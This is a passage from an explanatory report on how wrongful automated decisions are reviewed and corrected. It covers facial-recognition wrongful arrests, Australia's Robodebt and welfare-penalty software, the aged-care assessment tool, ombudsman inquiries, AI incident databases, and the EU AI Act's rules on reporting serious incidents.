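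In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and reporters have uncovered more since. The table lists those eight and two later ones.

| Person | Arrest | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | A receipt showed he had been about 30 miles away |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | He had tattoos on his arms and the thief did not |
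| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | He held the picture of the thief next to his own face |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, 2021 | Body camera footage showed police steering the victim towards his photo |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland, 2022 | His wife pointed out differences in height, age and teeth |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, 2022 | Photos showed differences from the thief, including a mole |
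| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant and the robber was not visibly pregnant |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | He had been in the bank that day on legitimate business |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was much taller than the suspect, and phone data placed him elsewhere |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, 2025 | Bank records placed her far from the fraud in North Dakota |

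In nearly every case, the accused person, a relative or a lawyer found evidence that the police could have checked before the arrest. Nobody discovered these mistakes by auditing the software. The consequences ranged from a night in a cell to, in Gatlin's case, more than a year in jail.

None of the ten had been convicted, so they never needed an innocence project or a review unit. Ten is also a minimum, because someone who had no alibi, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, would not be on the list. Others may not know that software was involved, because police often leave it out of their reports. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the facial recognition search that had identified him, but most defendants have no such ruling to rely on.

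Robert Williams's lawsuit produced the most detailed reforms. Detroit police had arrested him in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. A security contractor who had only watched the store's video had picked him from a line-up. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one, without independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

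The settlement's rule about line-ups is the most important. When Detroit officers arrested Woodruff, the department's policy already treated a facial recognition match as only a lead, but a line-up appeared to confirm the match. The audit also matters because it is meant to find people who never complained. But the settlement binds only Detroit. The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence to support the match.

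### From convictions to AI decisions

Gottlieb, the Registry and the commissions deal only with criminal convictions. Applying their experience to refused benefits, loans and jobs is an untested analogy, but parts of it seem fairly safe.

A reviewer of closed AI decisions should be independent of the deployer and able to demand its records without its consent. The reviewer should accept any plausible claim for review, such as Bismillah Bee's, and require strong proof only at the end, in line with Huang and Grote's two standards of evidence. It should also publish its rejections with reasons. A record like the Las Vegas spreadsheet would show outsiders whether the reviewer ever approves a claim.

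A confirmed error should also start a search for others like it. Cook County prosecutors had a list of 500 convictions involving Sergeant Watts, yet they mostly waited for defence lawyers to file claims. This search can be easier for AI decisions. A corrupt officer may have lied in one case and told the truth in the next, so a reviewer has to reinvestigate each one. A given version of a model treats identical inputs the same way, apart from any deliberate randomness. If the deployer kept the inputs, it could correct the fault, rerun thousands of old cases and see which results change.

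Finality also deserves less protection in AI decisions than in criminal convictions. Reopening a murder case can put a victim's family through another trial, and the state may have no living witnesses left. Recalculating a benefit raises neither problem. A deployer can fairly object to the cost of paying old claims, but that cost has little to do with how accurate a second decision would be.

Criminal cases are an imperfect comparison for AI decisions because they leave more records. Even a poor criminal trial leaves a transcript, exhibits, police notes and the names of the witnesses, and a defence lawyer has usually challenged some of the evidence. Malkinson's case could be reopened because someone had kept samples from the victim's clothing. An automated refusal may leave only a score and a date, and nobody has argued the affected person's side. Unless the deployer kept the kind of record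 that Ana's case called for, even an independent reviewer with full legal powers could learn nothing from the file.

The difference in scale is just as serious. Brooklyn's unit has eight lawyers and reports that a review takes 1.36 years on average. Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. If an expert could re-examine a denial in one day, checking 1 percent of them would take 41,000 working days, or roughly 190 people for a year. Charities and volunteer lawyers will work for a decade on the case of a man serving life, but they won't do that for a family that has lost 12 kilograms of rice a month.

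A review unit for AI decisions would therefore have to work differently from one for convictions. It could investigate a random sample of closed cases in depth, including those of people who never complained, and use its findings to decide which faults the deployer must look for in the rest. Dallas did something similar when it tested old evidence that nobody had asked it to test.

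## Can tribunals and ombudsmen stop a faulty system?

Tribunals and ombudsmen already do part of what such a review unit would do, since both can investigate a decision without the consent of the office that made it. Australia has used both against faulty welfare software, and its experience over the past decade shows where each falls short.

A tribunal settles one dispute at a time. Until 2024, Australians who had lost an internal review of a welfare decision could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. A tribunal member would decide the case afresh, considering any new evidence, and could set the decision aside. The department had to obey the ruling, but only in that person's case.

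An ombudsman investigates how public bodies treat people. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can open an investigation without a complaint, known as an own-motion investigation, and can examine a whole programme at once. The office can compel officials to produce documents and answer questions, but it cannot set aside a decision or order a department to switch off a computer system. It makes recommendations, and if a department ignores them, the ombudsman can take the matter to the prime minister and Parliament.

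Ombudsmen's powers differ between countries and sectors. The UK's parliamentary ombudsman generally has to wait for a complaint before investigating. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a bank to its decision if the customer accepts it, and Sweden's parliamentary ombudsmen can prosecute officials.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the department used yearly totals from the tax office.

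The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department spread a person's annual wages evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to explain. It demanded repayment from anyone who could not show that their reports were right.

Suppose Ben works for the first half of a year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. In simplified form, the benefit rule is:

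benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100), for incomes between 100 and 1,100 a fortnight

People who earn less than A$100 get the full A$500, and people who earn more than A$1,100 get nothing. Ben earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 a year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Real figures | Figures after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
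| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, Ben appears to owe A$5,850 of the A$6,500 he received, although he owes nothing. Averaging counted half his wages as earned in months when he did not work. The method would have been correct if he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so it was most dangerous for people with casual or seasonal jobs.

Ben could clear himself with payslips, but the scheme covered years as far back as 2010–11, and many people had thrown theirs away. Before Robodebt, department staff would often ask employers for the missing records, but the new process left that work to the person accused.

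A more sophisticated program would not have solved the legal problem. The law required the department to establish what Ben had actually earned each fortnight, and even a fairly accurate machine learning model could only have estimated it.

### Why the tribunal rulings changed so little

From 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average did not prove that anyone had been overpaid. Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member, gave such a ruling in March 2017, holding in substance that the department had to prove a debt and that a person's failure to produce old payslips did not prove one. *The Guardian* reported in September 2020 that documents from a later class action listed 76 rulings against debts of this kind.

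The department neither appealed these rulings nor applied their reasoning to other people. Welfare cases began in the tribunal's first tier, which heard them in private and did not publish its decisions. A ruling there did not bind the department in other cases, so officials could treat each loss as a dispute about one person's wages. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which published its decisions, and could then have reached the Federal Court. By accepting each loss, the department gave up a single debt and avoided the risk of a public defeat on the whole scheme.

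The people who won had no reason to appeal either. Those who lost or never went to the tribunal could not read the rulings that would have helped them.

How far the department planned this is less clear. Carney argued publicly from 2018 that its silence had kept the legal question from proper scrutiny. Carelessness probably also played a part, because the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme recommended that the departments set up a system for alerting senior staff to significant rulings. In either case, a department can lose repeatedly without changing what it does.

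### How an official misled the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman was in a better position to see the whole scheme. By the end of 2016, the press was reporting inaccurate debts and questioning whether averaging was legal. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had held legal advice since 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. The department later handed it over with more favourable advice from 2017, which its author had written under pressure. It falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014, and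 it withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that they had been advising on essentially the same scheme.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The department then resumed the scheme and ran it for more than two years. The Ombudsman's report made the scheme harder to challenge, because the government could answer critics by pointing to an independent inquiry.

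The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, an official at the Department of Human Services, for misleading colleagues in the other department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Neither Wilson nor Withnell will be prosecuted over these findings, because their key admissions to the anti-corruption commission cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

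In 2017 the Ombudsman had the power to demand documents, but its investigators accepted a false account of the documents they received and did not obtain the one that contradicted that account. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that departments be legally required to help with the Ombudsman's investigations. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the government has since carried out the recommendations about how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Such a duty gives honest officials a reason to speak up, but it may not deter someone who is prepared to lie.

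### Refunds and settlements

The scheme ended because people took the government to court. Victoria Legal Aid brought a case in early 2019 for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, and the department reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule. The lawyers then brought another for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

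When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. This roughly covered lost interest but did little for people who had gone without food or suffered a breakdown.

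In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. It also uncovered evidence that officials had known about the legal problem. The class action's lawyers used this to reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The victims' best chance of proper compensation therefore came from an inquiry with public hearings and sworn witnesses, which took place only because a new government had come to power.

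### A law that changed and software that did not

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. Those who do so repeatedly enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse meant losing four weeks of benefit and having to reapply. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that they did not, the computer immediately cancelled the payment.

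Until April 2022 the law said the government "must" cancel the payment in these circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. Someone who had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might now keep their benefit. But nobody changed the software or told officials to take the extra step, and the computer kept cancelling payments until July 2024.

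The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, found these cancellations unlawful. It also lists several programming faults:

| Problem | People affected |
|---|---|
| Automatic cancellation despite the new discretion | 964 |
| Automatic cancellation under another section, after the first pause | 45 |
| Two faults that kept people in the penalty zone too long | 1,165 |
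| A fault caused by repairing those two | 73 |
| Entry to the penalty zone before an assessment was complete | 88 |
| Cancellation two days too early | Under investigation in November 2024 |

The 964 people all received unlawful decisions, but some might still have lost their payment if an official had considered their circumstances properly. Nobody can know how many without looking at each case.

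The Ombudsman's account of how this happened is a warning for anyone who automates a legal rule. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote the amendment, which it saw as a way to give existing practice better legal support. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the computer worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood that the new wording was not designed for automated decisions. Services Australia, which pays benefits, asked about the change and described a meeting as "critically important", but soon accepted the department's assurance that its processes could stay the same.

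Routine checks missed the mistake. The department tested the software against its own business rules, which were out of date, so a program that broke the law could pass. The same could happen with a machine learning model that developers test only against past decisions. Appeals were also unlikely to expose the problem, because people who had lost their benefit would naturally argue about whether they had a good excuse.

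External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for advice about it and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July without announcing it, and told the Ombudsman in late November. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers.

The Ombudsman did not stop the main error, which had ended before the office heard of it. The investigation probably helped bring the rest of the system under scrutiny. Ombudsman investigations in Australia are normally private, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman launches investigation on Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) made this one public in February, on the ground that disclosure was in the public interest. A month later the department paused two more kinds of penalty, but its own legal and technical reviews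 were already under way, so the pause can't be credited to the Ombudsman alone. In June Deloitte found that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

The department accepted all the recommendations and told the Ombudsman that it was reviewing all the discretionary cancellations and paying compensation, but its reply did not give an amount. At the ordinary benefit rates of 2025, four weeks of lost payments came to about A$1,430 to A$1,670. Repaying four weeks to all 964 people would cost roughly A$1.5 million, excluding any compensation for unpaid rent or other hardship.

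The Ombudsman planned a second report on whether the process was fair and the compensation plan was adequate. The report appeared in December. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations that concerned the department.

### Aged care and the missing override

The law requires officials to follow the Integrated Assessment Tool, whereas the software in the two earlier cases broke the law. Since November 2025, Australia has used the tool to decide how much government-funded help older people receive at home. An assessor visits and answers a set of questions, and the software turns the answers into a funding level and a priority for receiving care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the part that sets funding levels as a rules-based algorithm.

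A person still formally makes the decision. According to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates decide each person's classification but must use the method the rules prescribe. An assessor who thinks the result is plainly wrong for the person being assessed cannot replace it. Experiments on human oversight have little relevance to this arrangement because their participants are free to disagree with a computer.

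It also weakens the tribunal. An Australian tribunal that reviews a decision on its merits generally has the same powers as the official who made it. If an assessor recorded that a woman could climb stairs when she cannot, the tribunal could correct the answer and have the classification recalculated. If every answer is right but the formula gives too little weight to dementia, the tribunal would probably have to reach the same result as the assessor.

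Requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported criticism that the Ombudsman would examine the complaints but not directly investigate the algorithm.

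The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but the investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often people received wrong ones, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The report also found that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One concerned explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other concerned a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

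The main recommendation was to change the law so that a delegate could substitute a different decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of the tool's classifications and priorities should reach Parliament in the first half of that year.

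The department's defence has some merit. Money for aged care is limited, and a standard method can stop two people with the same needs from getting different amounts because they met different assessors. If assessors could override results freely, generous ones might give their clients more at the expense of everyone still waiting. But overrides with written reasons would also provide evidence of possible faults in the algorithm. If assessors kept overriding it for people with dementia, the department would know to check how it assesses them.

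The department's evidence that the tool is accurate is less convincing. It cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee also called for assessors to have the power to override the algorithm. Whether assessors get this power now depends on Parliament.

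### An AI complaint to the European Ombudsman

The Australian cases all concern fixed rules, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, has dealt with a complaint about possible undisclosed use of general-purpose AI. A company that had unsuccessfully applied to the European Innovation Council for a grant suspected that the outside experts who assessed its proposal had left the assessment to an AI system.

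When the agency that runs the grants asked the experts, some admitted using AI, but only for secondary tasks such as editing their reviews and researching background. Anjinho (2026), the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in February by asking the agency for its internal records. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) announced her decision on 30 October. It did not help the company much, because she found insufficient grounds to pursue its complaint about the evaluation and concentrated on the rules for experts.

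The European Commission had recently told experts to use outside AI tools only for secondary tasks and to document what they did. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, the experts had to supply this documentation only after someone complained. Anjinho suggested that the Commission explore how they could provide it in advance.

That modest request addresses a real weakness. An applicant who does not know that an expert used AI has no reason to complain, and without a complaint the Commission would never see the record. Even a full record would depend on the experts' honesty, because an expert who pasted a whole proposal into a chatbot could call this background research. The agency also had to rely largely on what the experts told it.

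### Should there be an AI ombudsman?

Some researchers have proposed an ombudsman just for AI. In *AI4People* (2018), a set of recommendations for European policy, Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues suggested an "AI ombudsperson" to make sure that someone audits allegedly unfair uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that the government explore the idea as a way to support people harmed by AI.

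The best argument for a single office is that people would know where to go. Someone rejected by a hiring program might otherwise have to choose between an equality body, a data protection authority and an employment tribunal without knowing which law the program broke. A single office could also notice that a bank, a landlord and a local council had all bought the same faulty product, and it could employ specialists whom most complaint bodies can't afford. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that the European Ombudsman has 75 staff and recruited a dedicated AI officer in 2025.

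However, an AI ombudsman would have to decide what counts as AI. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, and a department could have spent months arguing that this fell outside the office's remit. People who did not know whether software was involved could not tell whether the office could take their complaint. Most complaints also depend on the law of a particular field, so an investigator judging an aged-care classification has to understand aged care at least as well as algorithms. An office that could only make recommendations would meet the same resistance as existing ombudsmen.

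A shared technical team that any ombudsman or tribunal could call on seems better. It would provide the specialists and could compare complaints across sectors, while people would keep using the complaint bodies they already know. A new ombudsman makes more sense where no complaint body exists, as in private recruitment in many countries, but a recruitment ombudsman should cover all hiring decisions, whether or not the employer used AI.

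### Making one ruling count for everyone

A ruling can help other people only if they and their advisers can read it. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy. This is an improvement, but publicity alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Carney published the legal objection in 2018, and the department went on averaging for another year. The Dutch tax authority also carried on after the national ombudsman warned it in 2017 about its treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits.

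A department that loses on a point that affects many people should therefore have to choose between appealing and complying. Suppose it had 28 days either to challenge a ruling that averaging was unlawful or to stop using it altogether. After the first clear defeat, the department would have had to defend the scheme publicly or end it.

Tribunal members make mistakes and disagree with one another, so one eccentric ruling could halt a national programme unless the duty is limited. It should apply only when a member finds that a rule or method is unlawful, not when someone wins on their own facts. The department could also keep the programme running during an appeal, as long as it did not collect disputed money. Collecting valid debts a few months late would have cost far less than refunding A$751 million and paying compensation.

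Some faults never produce a clear ruling, so someone has to find them by comparing cases. Each tribunal member may see only a handful of Robodebt appeals, and each appeal may seem to be about missing payslips. If the tribunal recorded the reason for every reversal in a standard form, a clerk could notice that the same reason kept appearing. Ombudsmen could add the complaints they receive to the same list. A sudden rise in challenges, like the one over aged-care assessments, should be enough to start an inquiry before anyone knows how many will succeed.

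The inquiry then needs people who can test the system. For the aged-care tool, clinicians could reassess a random sample of 500 older people without seeing the tool's results. If they disagreed with the tool in 50 cases, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between about 7 and 13 percent. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so two should see each person, and the investigators should count only cases where both disagree with the tool. This would take money and several months, but it would answer the question that the Ombudsman's investigation left open.

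Finally, ombudsmen's recommendations need a deadline. When Parliament changed the penalty rules in 2022, it also ordered the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to establish protections for people who use its digital services, covering matters such as bias, privacy and natural justice. It set no deadline. The department was still working on a draft when the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, and then decided to wait for a government-wide policy. More than three years after the order, the Ombudsman found that the protections still did not exist. A department should have to publish a reply to each recommendation within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and either give a date for carrying it out or explain to Parliament why it will not.

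## What do incident databases contribute?

Tribunals and ombudsmen mostly see complaints from their own country or sector. Incident databases collect cases from anywhere, so a council about to buy software could learn that the software has already failed elsewhere. The three public collections that researchers use most often don't handle complaints, so an affected person who submits a report gets no decision.

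### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. People submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and editors group those about the same event into a numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a near miss, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not investigate whether an allegation is true.

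The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has largely automated its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies clusters of articles that mention AI. Language models then classify each cluster as describing an incident, meaning actual harm, or a hazard, meaning harm that could plausibly follow. The models also write the summaries and merge duplicates.

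The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors select cases by hand. It also covers ordinary algorithms and automation, so a scheme like Robodebt clearly falls within its scope.

The sizes in the table come from Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, the OECD's *AIM* page, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The fields for AIAAIC come from *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

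| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Submissions and editors' own research, mostly news articles | A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day | Public sources and submissions |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm, plus wider controversies |
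| Who edits | People | Language models | People |
| Main fields | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed party, system | Summary, country, industry, people affected, type and severity of harm | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
| Size | Numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |

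The OECD monitor is so much larger partly because it includes hazards. In early December 2026, its newest entries included a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI and a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to protect against future code-breaking. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The four-day limit works for a car crash, but a wrongful decision may come to light years after it is made and take several more years to reverse.

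### From an arrest to an entry

Officers in Lawton, Oklahoma, arrested Kimberlee Williams on 23 June 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, a bank investigator had sent a picture of the thief to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied that Williams was a possible match. The bank passed her name to detectives in three counties but told only one of them that it came from facial recognition. The detectives apparently only compared photographs. Williams spent six months in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped all the charges.

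On 14 April 2026 the ACLU filed complaints with the three police departments and published an article about the case. The AI Incident Database added an entry, *Incident 1476* (2026), on 3 May. The entry's only attached report is the ACLU's article. It lists the three departments as deployers and "facial recognition system developers" as the developer, without naming a company.

Software then classified the entry under a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), listing AI as the main cause and a lack of capability or robustness as the type of failure. The ACLU argues instead that the face recognition software found someone who looked similar, as it was designed to do, and that the detectives failed to check the result. A researcher who relied on the automatic labels would attribute the arrest to a faulty model, although better police work would have prevented it.

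Almost five years passed before the editors had anything to add to the database, and they then took 19 days to add the case. Williams was free by then, and in April 2026 she was still asking for an apology.

### What an entry can achieve

The entry is more useful alongside similar ones. The ACLU of Georgia lists at least thirteen other people whom American police wrongly arrested after false facial recognition results. A department that knows only about its own case can dismiss it as a freak accident much more easily than one that knows about the others.

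Such a record can also, in principle, warn other deployers. In June 2020, the press reported Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, a year before Kimberlee Williams was arrested. A police force that read the reports could have reviewed its outstanding warrants for the same mistake. But two of the three Maryland departments apparently did not know that software had produced her name, so they could not have known which warrants to review.

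Researchers have found these collections useful. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) cites one study that used 283 publicly reported incidents to classify the ways AI systems fail and another that used 321 to classify privacy risks. Pi and colleagues found some of their 43 disputes in an incident database.

Incident databases do not provide error rates. Ten wrongful arrests from 1,000 searches would be a much higher rate than ten from a million, but the databases do not record how many searches police ran. For this reason, Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat counts as safety rates. The number of entries also doesn't show how many people were harmed. Incident 1585, for example, is a single entry about Discord, a chat platform whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

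The editors cannot make organisations respond, and few do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Editors had started tagging official responses in 2023, but only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then had one. Even that figure overstates the response rate, because 97 percent of the tagged responses did not meet the database's own definition. Many were reactions from victims or campaigners, or remarks obtained by journalists. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, and none explained what the organisation would do differently.

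The editors' guide lists "redress" as a type of response, with refunds, reinstatement and apologies as examples. Editors can record that a claimant received a refund, but they have no way to obtain one for her.

### Which wrong decisions are missing

Atherton's roundup covers the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of them and political influence operations for 25. Eight concern public-sector power and automated institutional decisions, and five concern employment, pricing and profiling, but some of those thirteen are about things like petrol prices or a military strike. Only six of the 148 (4 percent) appear from their titles to involve decisions about particular people: two wrongful arrests, the Discord bans, disrupted access to social grants in South Africa, the secret scoring of job applicants, and layoffs at Meta.

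Incident databases miss many wrong decisions because a refused housing benefit, unlike a deepfake of a prime minister, usually doesn't make the news. Richards and colleagues note that the reports are almost exclusively in English and that large technology companies appear in 35 percent of incidents. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that harms "unfolding as ordinary administration" may be underrepresented.

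*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because people report so few harms, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of incident. That may be true, but a lower bound of a handful of incidents is not much help when Medicare Advantage insurers alone issue millions of denials a year.

Editors can find more incidents by searching other sources. The roundup contains unusually many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press. Searching tribunal rulings and ombudsmen's reports in the same way would probably reveal many wrong decisions that no newspaper covered. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor.

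### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to a regulator that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, call the reporter if they need more detail, then remove anything that could identify the person. They send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, but cannot order anyone to act.

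Reporters also get limited protection. If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not normally fine them or suspend their licence, although it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people who have committed another violation in the past five years. The system has received more than two million reports.

Reporting on medical devices relies more on legal requirements. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Under-reporting has been a problem for decades. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of device problems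 in hospitals, and that the more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress later required hospitals to report, but some reports were still kept from the public. In 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports since 2016 to a separate FDA archive that doctors and patients could not see. The FDA then ended the arrangement and released the data.

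A caseworker who notices that a system keeps flagging the wrong families is like a pilot who has had a near miss. Both know about the fault before the public does, and both may fear for their jobs if they report it. An independent body that accepts confidential reports would suit AI decisions well, provided it protects individual employees and does not shield the deployer from its victims' claims. But caseworkers lack one reason pilots have to report, which is that they could be in the next crash, so the law should also require deployers to report faults.

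Affected people should also be able to report incidents directly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. An automated monitor can detect a server crash, but nothing would have alerted it that Bismillah Bee's husband did not own a car.

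### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". It does not include near misses.

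The Act gives the provider two days to report a disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which involves people in several member states. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 days in most other cases, including most breaches of rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

The clause on fundamental rights is the relevant one for most AI decisions. It should cover a recruitment program that illegally screens out women. Ana's refusal is a harder case. The false default in her file may qualify, because EU data protection law requires accurate data and protects a fundamental right, but authorities could not handle a report about every wrong entry in a credit file. The clause does not cover a serious mistake that breaches no obligation to protect fundamental rights.

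Breaches of rights are also harder to notice than deaths. A provider may need statistics from thousands of decisions to discover that its product discriminates, and the bank or employer using the product holds those statistics. Any discrimination they report could be used as evidence against them, so both companies have a reason not to look hard for it.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, after the Act's August deadline for the guidance. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template includes a question about when an incident ended but doesn't define "ended", so a provider could give the date it fixed the software or the date the harm stopped. They find that the questions about who was affected focus narrowly on users. If "user" means the person operating the software, a welfare office could describe its caseworkers and leave out the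 families who lost their benefits.

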